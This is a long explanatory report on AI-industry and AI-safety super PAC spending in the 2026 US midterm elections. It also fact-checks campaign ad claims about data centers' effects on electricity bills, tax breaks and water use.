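Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It supports a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traced $125 million in donations to the group from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz, and that firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their share is not OpenAI's money, though Brockman has an obvious interest in how governments regulate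 the company.

Leading the Future passes most of what it spends to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile in researcher Molly White's database of technology money, traces this design to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network. The two groups share a strategist. Leading the Future's network also includes Build American AI, a dark-money group (a politically active nonprofit that does not have to name its donors).

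Public First has much the same structure. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a former member of Congress from the party it supports runs each one. The parent nonprofit, Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors either, but Anthropic has disclosed giving it $40 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's total in June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million, so most of the money at that point came from donors the public could not identify.

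Anthropic barred Public First Action from using the company's first $20 million to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The nonprofit still passed about $24 million to its three super PACs, by Koltai's figures. If it kept to Anthropic's terms, other donors supplied that money. The restriction has limited effect, because a gift that covers a nonprofit's other work frees the rest of its budget for elections. Anthropic's employees also gave the super PACs about $3.2 million directly, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

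Despite labels like "pro-AI" and "skeptic", both sides accept some rules, including protections for children online. They mainly disagree about whether federal law should override state laws. White said in an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) that their antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business, so backing from either Public First or Leading the Future doesn't show whether a candidate is independent of the industry.

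In Oklahoma, both networks supported Kevin Hern, the Republican running for the Senate. Defending Our Values spent $808,341 to support him, and Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists a $252,901 purchase for him by American Mission.

### What federal filings add up to

In an October 30 analysis for Newsweek, Rouhandeh put independent expenditures by pro-AI groups at over $29 million. An independent expenditure is money that an outside group reports spending for or against a named federal candidate, and it does not go to the candidate's campaign. The pro-AI groups spent about $18.5 million backing Republicans and $11 million backing Democrats. Groups skeptical of AI spent $9 million against Republicans, under $1 million against Democrats, and another $11 million supporting candidates.

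Those totals appear to leave out the most expensive AI fight of the campaign, the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, New York state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million for him. Rouhandeh named only two candidates with over $1 million in support from skeptic groups, and neither was Bores. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

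Later filings give more complete totals. The totals for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed. Those for Public First combine the December 1 figures from *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, two pages of a tracker run by Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy.

| Network | For Democrats | Against Democrats | For Republicans | Against Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
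| Leading the Future | $10.6 million | $8.2 million | $18.8 million | $0 | $37.6 million |
| Leading the Future, without Bores | $10.6 million | $0 | $18.8 million | $0 | $29.4 million |
| Public First | $17.9 million | $0 | $7.0 million | $1.4 million | $26.4 million |
| Public First, without Bores | $2.9 million | $0 | $7.0 million | $1.4 million | $11.3 million |

Newsweek's figure of "over $29 million" almost exactly matches Leading the Future's total without its spending against Bores, so the pro-AI side spent closer to $38 million. Republicans received 64 percent of the money it spent supporting candidates, which gives Democrats some basis for calling them the industry's favored party. But the industry also spent over $10 million to help Democrats, and the $8.2 million it spent against Bores was in a primary that another Democrat was bound to win.

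Excluding the Bores race, Public First spent more than twice as much supporting Republicans as Democrats. The network looks mainly Democratic only because of that race.

Public First's network also accounts for very little of the $9 million that Newsweek found skeptics spending against Republicans. It spent $1.4 million against Republicans, about half of it against Daniel Franzese, while supporting his Republican rival for a Florida House seat. Other groups must have spent at least $7.5 million of the total. Their biggest target was Jon Husted in Ohio, in one of the year's closest Senate races, so some of them may have cared as much about winning the Senate for Democrats as about AI policy.

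### Mostly primaries and safe seats

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The networks may also have planned to spend early, since primaries have fewer voters and usually cost less to influence.

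Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left, according to Stan. It could therefore have afforded far more ads, but chose to be cautious.

The largest exception was Darline Graham, the Republican who took her late brother Lindsey Graham's South Carolina Senate seat in July. The network spent $5.2 million to support her. About half came from Building the Future, a super PAC the network created to back candidates who favor data centers. Transformer's *Building the Future* lists $2.51 million in spending, all of it for Graham. This is the clearest case of the AI industry funding a candidate because of data centers.

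Husted was the most prominent Republican whom Democrats called a servant of the industry, but he isn't among the eight candidates on whom Leading the Future spent the most, each with a total of about $1 million or more. He had much more help from the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, about as much as the two AI networks spent on all their races. A voter could reasonably connect Husted to technology money, but very little of the money in these filings came from the AI networks.

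### What the filings leave out

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark-money groups by late September. The center, which wants tighter campaign finance law, counted what donors gave. Newsweek's $64 million is what groups spent on candidates, so adding the two figures would count many dollars twice. The difference between them gives some idea of how much went to lobbying, issue ads and overhead, or was left unspent.

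Dark-money groups are the largest gap in the public record. They have to report federal election spending only when they buy ads about candidates or give to a PAC that discloses its donors. The Innovation Council, a nonprofit that supports Trump's AI agenda, promised to spend $100 million, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of federal election spending. The group may have spent the money on something it didn't have to report, or it may not have spent it.

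Federal filings also omit state races, where decisions about data centers matter most. Meta put more than $65 million into at least four super PACs, according to The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*. Two, with about $65 million between them, were dormant in June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a website that tracks the spending. The other two were active in Texas and Illinois. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed PAC had spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, including races for the legislature. That sum is small compared with Leading the Future's. Meta owns data center campuses in Texas, where state and local officials have argued over whether to regulate such sites.

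Newsweek's figures also exclude gifts made directly to candidates, which federal law caps, and money that companies and executives gave to party committees. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times opinion article by two campaigners against the industry, lists Tom Barrett, the Michigan Republican, among those who took substantial contributions from technology executives. It also calls Senator Susan Collins of Maine the top recipient in Congress of donations from Palantir, a data analysis company. Direct gifts are much smaller than super PAC spending, but they give voters better evidence of a candidate's relationship with a donor than a super PAC's ads do, because candidates choose whether to accept them.

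The filings can be vague even about money that groups report. In May the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big had routed payments through shell companies to hide how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). If the allegation is right, the totals may still be accurate, but outsiders can't tell who made the ads or what they cost.

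Elon Musk may have outspent both AI networks. In August he was reportedly planning to spend about $200 million on the midterms, up from at least $100 million in July reports, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Turn to Elon Musk and AI Super PACs for a Bailout*. That would be three times the networks' combined spending on candidates, but it is a planned amount, not a total from filings. Musk owns a large stake in AI data centers, but he also has political aims unrelated to them, so calling all of his money AI money would exaggerate the industry's role. His spending does make Democratic ads about his ties to Republicans easier to defend than ads about Leading the Future, which supported both parties.

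Some of the industry's employees organized against its richest donors. The Guardrails Alliance collects small donations from rank-and-file workers at the large AI companies and campaigns for stronger oversight, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Its slogan, "AI billionaires are buying our elections", resembles the language of that year's attack ads. The group had a far smaller budget than the networks, but it also shows that "the AI industry" was not a single donor.

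### Why the ads rarely mentioned AI

Think Big and American Mission both used money from Leading the Future to pay for ads that praised candidates for opposite stances on MAGA, the movement named after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", and did not mention AI. In Utah, Think Big's online ad told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission's ad praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

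Koltai reviewed more than 300 online video ad campaigns by the two networks and found that many never mentioned AI. The networks chose candidates for their views on AI but wrote ads for voters who cared about other issues. A super PAC gets the same ally in Congress whether the candidate wins by promising to fight Trump or to help him. Distrust of AI in both parties gave Leading the Future another reason to avoid the subject, since an ad that revealed its purpose could have hurt the candidate.

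The simpler explanation for leaving AI out of the ads is that few voters treated it as a priority. Fear of a backlash can't fully explain this, because Public First was campaigning for safeguards that most voters would probably have liked, and its affiliates also ran ads that did not mention AI. Those ads supported Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat, both in Texas, and took opposite sides on Trump.

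Super PAC names such as "American Mission" and "Defending Our Values" don't help viewers either, because they could belong to almost any cause. To find out who was paying, a viewer would have to follow transfers through several committees. Trackers that search ads for "AI" or "data center" miss these ads entirely, so counts of data center ads cover attacks on the industry much better than they cover the industry's own advertising.

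### The campaign to defend data centers

The industry defended data centers openly, but mostly in ads that weren't about a particular candidate. On August 31, Build American AI announced a campaign of advertising, local organizing and research that would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group had about $50 million in the bank in total. The group planned to spend "millions of dollars" on the campaign but gave no exact figure, according to *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026).

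The campaign argued that the United States must build the infrastructure to lead the world in AI, and could do so while protecting families and the environment. The group also adapted its message to different audiences. Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, found some ads with waving flags and warnings about an AI race, and others that promised "a more inclusive economy" alongside stock photos of young Black professionals. In one post, the group wrote that data centers "are not evil" and called them "job providers". In other posts, it blamed groups aligned with China for helping to stall projects, citing a report that Ecarma considers dubious.

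That last argument was a poor way to win people over, because it implied that residents worried about water or electric bills had fallen for foreign propaganda. The group was more conciliatory on policy. It held up Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models and praised Governor Greg Abbott's demand that companies pay for what they consume, even though he had ordered an audit.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, had started earlier. Since 2024 it has set up groups in eight states, such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, counted nearly 54 million YouTube views for their ads in five of those states. The ads promise well-paid jobs and assure viewers that data centers cover their own energy costs. Fewer people may have seen the ads than the count suggests, because YouTube can show one viewer the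 same ad many times and advertisers can buy views. But the count does show that the industry was reaching a large audience while its opponents were running many broadcast ads.

AdImpact did not identify any election ads that made an overtly positive case for data centers. Build American AI said it was focusing "on the issues and not specific races" for now. The trade association's ads promoted an industry, so a count of election ads would normally exclude them. Pew, which also counted such ads, did find supportive ones.

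Building the Future, a super PAC created to elect candidates who favor data centers, began running ads for Graham in mid-October. AdImpact gave its answer at the end of that month, so unless the firm missed those ads, they promoted Graham on grounds other than her support for data centers. She had said at a debate in August that "we need to build data centers", and her opponent, Annie Andrews, was calling her "Data Center Darline", so ads repeating her position would have helped Andrews.

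### What a donation can show

Candidates don't control super PACs, so the groups' spending shows more about what donors expect than about a politician's loyalty. According to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*, American Mission spent $509,067 on ads for Laurie Buckhout in her Republican primary, and Democrats later attacked her for having the industry's support. The donors were choosing her over other Republicans and had not yet had to choose between her and a Democrat.

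Donors also support candidates who don't need their help. White describes how Fairshake spreads small sums over races its candidates are sure to win, which rewards friends and raises its success rate. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on another Texas Republican, Jessica Steinmann, and both won their primaries outright. If a candidate would have won anyway, the donor probably spent the money to earn goodwill or to claim a winner.

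Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that the spending "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". The usual reply is that donors choose politicians who already agree with them, so the money and the votes would go together even if no politician changed their mind. Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United, a group that opposes big money in politics, told the newspaper that the super PACs were "following signals", which supports that reply, but also that they expected a return, which is a reason to doubt it.

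Newsweek's policy scores, which run from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (strongly supportive), are consistent with the idea that donors look for politicians who agree with them. Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, and Republicans received most of the pro-AI money. Ritchie Torres of New York, one of the Democrats who received the most help from Leading the Future, has an overall score of 3.4, which suggests that the network was looking for Democrats who were friendlier to AI than most of their party.

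The scores explain the attacks on Republicans less well. Husted's score on data centers is 3.2, below his party's average, yet skeptic groups spent more against him than against anyone else. These groups seem to have responded to his record as lieutenant governor and to the closeness of his race. Graham, who received the most pro-AI money, has no score because she had been in the Senate for only a few months. The donors could judge her by what she said, and she had endorsed data centers about two months before Building the Future began running ads for her.

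Such scores depend heavily on judgment. NOTUS, a Washington news site, sorted 256 members of Congress by their attitude to AI and found a strikingly partisan split. Newsweek found the parties mixed on AI overall and clearly divided only on data centers. NOTUS's reporter called the method "inherently subjective", and very few members are simply for or against AI.

Votes are firmer evidence, but the most useful one took place before the main AI super PACs existed. In May 2025, 215 House Republicans voted for a version of Trump's tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group. The Senate removed the ban. Leading the Future didn't launch until August, so its money can't have bought those votes. But OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the ban, and earlier donations or lobbying may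 have influenced members. Members could also have supported the bill for its tax and spending provisions without caring about AI.

Even Public First didn't choose whom to support based on the vote. It spent $599,445 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who had supported the bill, but about $1.8 million for Hern and Celeste Maloy, who were also in the House when almost every Republican voted for it. Evans's competitive seat may have mattered more to the group than his vote.

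Separating influence from agreement would take scores from before and after the money arrived, and a comparison with similar politicians who received none:

influence = change in recipients' scores − change in similar nonrecipients' scores

If recipients moved 0.5 points toward the industry and similar members who received no money moved 0.3, the money might explain the 0.2-point difference. Newsweek published one set of scores in September, after most of the spending, so its data can't show whether recipients moved more than similar members.

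Such a comparison could still miss some of the industry's influence. A super PAC that spends $8.2 million against one state legislator also warns every other politician who might write an AI safety law. Someone who drops a bill out of fear, without receiving industry money, would count as a nonrecipient. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress came from such fear.

On data centers, at least, donations did not keep politicians publicly loyal to the industry. Abbott had large donors who had invested in the data center boom, yet he publicly turned against it. Voters' anger seems to have mattered more to him than his donors' wishes, though the industry's praise for his plan suggests he found terms that voters and donors could both accept.

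## Were the claims in the ads true?

Data centers pushed up electricity bills in the region that includes Ohio and Pennsylvania, but some candidates exaggerated the amount or blamed a single politician for it. The ads were broadly right that the companies got large tax breaks. Claims about water and farmland are most accurate when they are about particular places. The complaint that data centers bring few lasting jobs is true once they are built, but it doesn't count the construction work.

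Fact-checkers published little about individual ads. Five days before the vote, FactCheck.org published *Data Centers and Electricity Prices* (McDonald, 2026), which addressed the ads' price claims as a group. PolitiFact, another fact-checking site, rated social media posts by Sherrod Brown and Senator Elizabeth Warren, and examined figures used by a candidate for governor of Florida. Those checks are still useful because the ads often made the same arguments as the posts.

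### How a data center can affect a household's bill

An ad for David Crowley in Wisconsin warned that data centers would make energy bills "skyrocket", and Byron Donalds said in Florida that they "jack up utility rates". That can happen only if other customers pay some of the cost of serving a data center.

Data centers can raise electricity prices through the wholesale market, where power plants sell electricity. The grid operator generally uses the cheapest plants first and pays all of them the price of the most expensive one it needs. A data center running day and night adds to demand, so the operator uses expensive plants more often. In some regions, electricity suppliers must also buy capacity, which means paying power plants to be available when demand peaks. Data centers may also need new substations and high-voltage lines, and utilities recover the cost from customers over many years.

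State regulators decide how to divide much of the cost among customers. A utility asks its state commission to approve rates that cover its spending plus a profit, and the commission sets different rates for households, businesses and very large customers. If the rate for data centers is too low, other customers pay the difference. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told PolitiFact that utilities and commissions shield data center rates from public review.

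Wholesale costs are only part of a bill, which makes them easy to misuse. In June, Warren wrote that people living near large data centers had seen their bills rise by "as much as 267%" in five years. The figure came from a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices at particular points on the grid. McCullough (2026), in *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, rated the claim Mostly False, because the supply portion of a bill makes up only about 30 to 50 percent of the total. If a utility passed on a 267 percent increase in full, the bill would rise by

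0.30 × 267 = 80 percent, or 0.50 × 267 = 134 percent

The comparison also started in April 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand for electricity. Average residential prices nationwide rose 42 percent in the five years before Warren's post. The largest increase McCullough cited was 94 percent, in Washington, D.C.

The Florida candidate, James Fishback, used figures of 30 to 40 percent for electric bills. PolitiFact found no news report, government analysis or study to support them.

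### What PJM's auctions added to bills

The best evidence for the ads' claims comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead by forecasting the highest demand, adding a reserve and accepting offers from power plants until it has enough. Every plant it accepts receives the same price, so a modest increase in demand can raise the cost of capacity for the whole region.

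PJM's capacity price was $28.92 per megawatt-day (one megawatt of capacity kept available for one day) for the year beginning in June 2024, and $269.92 the next year. In the three auctions since then, it has been between $325 and about $333, and would have gone higher without temporary caps, according to Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator.

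PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated what the auctions would have cost without data centers. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction to data centers. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges over four auctions, or 46 percent.

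According to Power Magazine, PJM warned that customers won't necessarily pay the full $16.4 billion, because some utilities own power plants or have separate contracts that protect them from the auction price.

Many of the data centers behind these charges didn't exist yet. In a January analysis, the monitor found that forecasts for future data centers had raised capacity prices by 61 percent, while existing and committed ones had raised them by 4 percent (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *Watchdog*, 2026). Data center demand in PJM's peak forecast rose from 7,927 megawatts for the 2025 auction year to 21,470 megawatts for the auction year beginning in 2028. Households could be paying for data centers that companies never build. This makes the claim about bills more plausible in places like Pennsylvania, where developers had planned far more data centers than they had opened.

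The 46 percent share comes from comparing the market with one that has no data centers, so it doesn't rule out other causes. PJM attributed the first large price jump to declining supply and changes in its market rules as well as higher demand. When supply is this tight, removing any one of those causes could lower the price a lot, so shares calculated this way could add up to more than 100 percent. Supply hasn't kept pace with demand. According to PJM, new plants and upgrades provided only 525 of the 139,595 megawatts that plants offered in the latest auction.

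The caps also complicate the estimate. McCullough reports that data centers raised capacity costs by 174 percent in the first of the four auctions, or nearly two thirds of the total. Their share was 38 percent in the latest auction, even though forecast demand from data centers had almost tripled. A cap holds down the actual price, which the monitor compares with an estimated price without data centers that might have been below the cap anyway. This shrinks the measured effect of data centers, even though the shortage may be getting worse.

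#### A household's share

A household's capacity cost depends on how much electricity it uses when the whole grid is busiest:

monthly cost = price per megawatt-day × household's peak demand in megawatts × days in the month

Suppose a household uses 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) at the peak, perhaps with the air conditioner and several appliances running. An average month has 30.4 days.

| Year beginning | Price per megawatt-day | Cost per day | Cost per month |
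|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | $28.92 | $28.92 × 0.003 = $0.087 | $0.087 × 30.4 = $2.64 |
| June 2026 | $329.17 | $329.17 × 0.003 = $0.988 | $0.988 × 30.4 = $30.02 |

The increase is about $27 a month. If data centers caused 46 percent of the 2026 cost, their part is

$30.02 × 0.46 = $13.81 a month

This is a simplification. Suppliers have to buy somewhat more capacity than their customers' peak demand, which would raise the cost, but earlier contracts can delay or reduce it.

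The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that in the first half of 2026 data centers' effect on capacity prices added $11.11 to the average wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour, bringing it to $114.50. At that rate, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours (0.9 megawatt-hours) a month would pay about $10 more a month. This is lower than the $14 figure mainly because it spreads the cost evenly over all electricity use, including factories that run at a steady rate, while households use more of their power at peak times.

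An increase of $10 to $14 a month comes to $120 to $170 a year. The average Ohio household's electric bill was $155.65 in June 2026, so the increase would be 6 to 9 percent of it. That's enough for people to notice, and many would be right to feel annoyed, but "skyrocket" is far too strong a word for it.

The calculation covers only capacity. Bowring says data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs in PJM, which would make their full effect larger. The total wholesale cost in PJM rose by $38 per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and energy accounted for $23 of that. But data centers did not cause the whole increase. War in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had raised the price of natural gas, and the winter had been unusually cold.

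### Why more demand can also lower rates

Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called data centers a "massive force to reduce the price of electricity", according to McDonald. He was contradicting many of the midterm ads, but there is a serious argument for his view. Utilities have large fixed costs for plants and wires, and more sales spread those costs over more electricity:

average rate = fixed costs ÷ electricity sold + running costs per kilowatt-hour

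A data center that uses spare capacity can lower other people's bills, while one that arrives when the grid is full will probably raise them unless it pays the extra cost itself. For example, a hypothetical utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs and annual sales of 10 billion kilowatt-hours has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data center buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year and the utility needs no new equipment, that charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $400 million a year on new plants and lines, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. It stays at 10 cents if the extra spending is $200 million a year.

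Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center, concluded in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025) that the effect of data centers on retail prices "could go either way". The laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), which updates its price data through 2025, still describes the effects of growing demand as varied.

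*Caught in the Current* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, found that growth in electricity demand across the country is correlated with lower electricity prices. This doesn't prove that data centers lowered prices, since companies look for places where electricity is already cheap. Rhodium also warned that the size of the new projects could change the relationship, and found that proposed data centers had already raised prices in the PJM electricity market.

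New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) describes how Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University tried to measure the local effect by comparing household bills across 24 states from 2014 to 2024, using 2,277 data centers. Monthly bills were about $2.09 higher in ZIP codes with a data center, on an average bill of $164. When he compared only places where bills had been similar before the data center opened, the difference fell to $0.90 and was no longer statistically significant.

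Garimella then looked at whole utility territories, because utilities usually charge the same rates throughout the area they serve. The estimated effect was an extra $0.35 a month, or $2 less when he gave larger utilities more weight. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Garimella's article "Mostly Not. Yet." is good evidence that the average data center of the past decade didn't noticeably raise its neighbors' bills. It is much weaker evidence about the bills voters were receiving in 2026, because the data end before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025 and many of the AI data centers now planned are far larger than the ones he studied. A comparison of neighboring areas also can't detect a regional price increase that affects them all.

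The Institute for Energy Research, a group that favors free energy markets, concluded that the data don't support blaming data centers for higher prices. *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the utility industry made much the same case. The national evidence partly supports them, but the monitor's estimates for PJM contradict them. Prices also rose 73 percent in Maine and 58 percent in New York over five years, and both states are outside PJM, so a large increase alone doesn't show that data centers caused it.

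The strength of the claim therefore depends on where a candidate made it. Brown had better grounds for it in Ohio than Donalds had in Florida, where no capacity auction links household bills to a regional price. Texas has no such auction either, but data centers could still raise bills there by increasing demand for energy and for new power lines, so Gina Hinojosa's version is plausible but harder to quantify.

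Mary Peltola's claim that data centers were raising Alaskans' bills had the weakest basis. The state's power grids aren't connected to the rest of the country, so PJM's prices can't affect households there. Data centers elsewhere could make transformers and other equipment more expensive, and Rhodium found that they were contributing to a shortage. But voters who heard the claim would probably imagine a more direct effect.

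### Blaming one official for regional prices

On July 1, Brown wrote on X that Ohioans' utility rates had risen $663 a year since the state passed the "Jon Husted-backed" House Bill 6. The 2019 law made customers subsidize failing power plants, and the utility FirstEnergy spent $60 million on bribes to get it passed. Husted promoted the law as lieutenant governor, but prosecutors have not charged him with a crime.

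In *Sherrod Brown blames HB 6 for electric bill spike*, Abernethy (2026) rated the post Half True for PolitiFact. The average bill had risen by about that much between October 2019 and January 2026, but the experts she consulted attributed most of the increase to data centers, fuel prices and regional auctions. Noah Dormady, an energy policy specialist at Ohio State University who had testified as an expert witness in the bribery trial, called it "irresponsible" to blame the law for the whole increase.

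The Half True rating seems generous, because the January bill that Brown used included no charge for the law's coal or nuclear subsidies. The coal subsidies cost households $1.30 to $1.50 a month and ended in May 2025. The legislature repealed the nuclear subsidies before FirstEnergy collected any money from them. But the law also weakened the state's energy efficiency and renewable power requirements, and those changes remain, so it may still have had some effect on bills.

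About two weeks after the post, Brown's ad accused Husted of cutting tax deals "while ordinary residents watched their electricity bills explode", Signal Ohio reported. Data centers explain the increase better than House Bill 6 does. But the ad only implies a connection between the tax deals and the higher bills, and viewers could easily conclude that Husted's deals had caused the whole increase.

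Another ad supporting Brown explicitly accused Husted of "causing electric bills to spike by thousands of dollars", according to NPR. An average household's yearly bill can't have risen by that much, because it was only about $1,868 at the June rate. PolitiFact's bill figures imply an increase of about $800 a year since October 2019, although its article gives $702.

The ad was false as most viewers would understand it, though it might have meant the total over several years. If bills had risen steadily to that level, the extra payments since 2019 would add up to roughly $2,700, but that includes fuel, equipment and every other cause. Data centers began affecting capacity costs only in June 2025, and at $120 to $170 a year, their effect would take more than a decade to add up to $2,000.

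It was also wrong to suggest that Husted controlled the price. PJM sets capacity prices across a region of 67 million people, so data centers in Virginia raise costs in Ohio. Ohioans would still have paid more if Husted had kept every data center out of the state. He did help recruit some of the data centers in Ohio, so he bears a small part of the responsibility.

Brown nevertheless called Husted the "point man for these 230 or 240 new data centers in Ohio" in an interview quoted in WYSU's *Ohio's US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). Cleanview counted 80 operating data centers and 140 planned ones, so Brown's number is close only if it includes the planned ones. Husted left state government in January 2025, and developers have proposed many projects across the country since then.

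Governors can do a little more about regional prices. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro reached an agreement with PJM that capped them. The cap saved customers an estimated $13.1 billion over its first two auctions, the market monitor told Utility Dive. Shapiro had also welcomed data centers that added to demand, so it would be unfair to simply attack or defend his record. Capping prices also gives companies less reason to build power plants. Even at the capped prices, PJM's last two auctions left it short of its target reserves.

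Candidates of both parties promised to make data centers pay for their own power. In PJM that wouldn't be enough to protect other customers, because a company can pay for every megawatt it uses and still raise the auction price that everyone else pays. For this reason, Bowring thinks that under PJM's current rules technology companies can't keep the pledge they made at the White House in March. He wants them to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

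### Tax breaks

The ad against Husted also accused him of "giving corporations over $2.5 billion in out of control tax breaks". NPR's report doesn't give a source for the number. The amount is plausible if it covers several years. An independent report estimated that Ohio's tax breaks for data centers cost the state more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025 alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds*.

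Most of the money comes from exemptions from sales tax. A business normally pays the tax when it buys equipment, and Ohio's state rate is 5.75 percent. A company with an exemption that buys $1 billion worth of servers saves

$1 billion × 0.0575 = $57.5 million

A company saves on tax again when it replaces its equipment, which may be only a few years later. If the estimate counts only the state's share of the tax, a loss of $1 billion in one year would mean about $17 billion in untaxed purchases. That total is believable for all companies during a building boom, since Amazon alone says it has invested $70 billion in Ohio since 2016.

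A legislature that exempts data center equipment from tax usually doesn't know how much companies will buy, so an old tax break can suddenly become expensive. Ohio's 2011 exemption predated the AI boom, and its cost grew with the industry. Downs notes that the tax breaks were costing less in 2015, when Brown was praising data centers. That makes both Brown's change of position and Husted's early enthusiasm easier to defend.

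In the spring of 2026, after the report on lost revenue, Governor Mike DeWine paused new tax breaks for data centers. Because DeWine was a Republican who had worked alongside Husted for six years, his decision supports the ad's complaint more strongly than a statement from Brown's campaign would. Companies that already had tax breaks could presumably keep them.

"Lost revenue" may overstate what the state gave up. Suppose Ohio exempts companies from $1 billion in tax, but half of the spending would have gone to another state without the exemption. Ohio loses the $500 million it could have collected, but gains whatever other taxes the additional data centers and their workers pay. If almost every company would have come anyway, the loss is close to the full $1 billion. Supporters and critics of tax breaks mostly disagree about how much of the spending would have come anyway, and nobody can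 observe that directly.

Local governments may benefit financially from data centers even when the state doesn't. A 2024 review by Virginia's legislature found that data centers brought in local tax revenue. President Trump said in August that "the taxes paid, are just enormous". That can be true for a rural county that can tax a huge new building, even if the state collects no sales tax on the equipment inside.

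The least accurate word in the ad is "giving". Husted backed the exemption but didn't create it, and almost all of the year in which the state lost more than $1 billion came after he had left for Washington. The ad could accurately have said that he supported tax breaks that cost billions.

Hinojosa's claim that Greg Abbott gave data centers "billions" in tax breaks needs the same correction, because a governor shares responsibility for tax policy with the legislature. Still, Abbott had far more influence over it than a lieutenant governor of Ohio. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy 2026) puts the cost of Texas's tax break at more than $1 billion a year, so the total would pass $2 billion within two years. Abbott also promised to seek an end to the exemption, which he would have had little reason to do if the cost were trivial.

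### Water and farmland

Ads about water and land usually made promises rather than checkable claims. Tom Tiffany, for example, promised to protect Wisconsin's farms from technology developers, implying a threat without saying how many acres the farms might lose.

Many data centers use water to cool their computers. Some evaporate it, so it doesn't return directly to the local supply. Others reuse the same water or cool with air. Using less water can mean using more electricity, so a company that addresses one complaint in the ads may make another worse. Power plants that supply a data center may also need water, sometimes in a different state.

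Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data center complex in New Mexico, near the Mexican border, in a region already short of water. Levy reports that the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged well permits that would supply the project with millions of gallons. Farmers and ranchers also worry about their water rights, according to Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer from a pecan-farming family who was running for the county commission as a Republican.

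The environmental group argued that the state had ignored its rules on notifying the public, so its challenge doesn't prove that the project would leave farms without water. "Millions of gallons" is also ambiguous. One million gallons a year would cover about three acres to a depth of one foot, while one million gallons a day would cover more than 1,100 acres to that depth over a year. Voters need to know the period, and how much water the local aquifer or river can spare.

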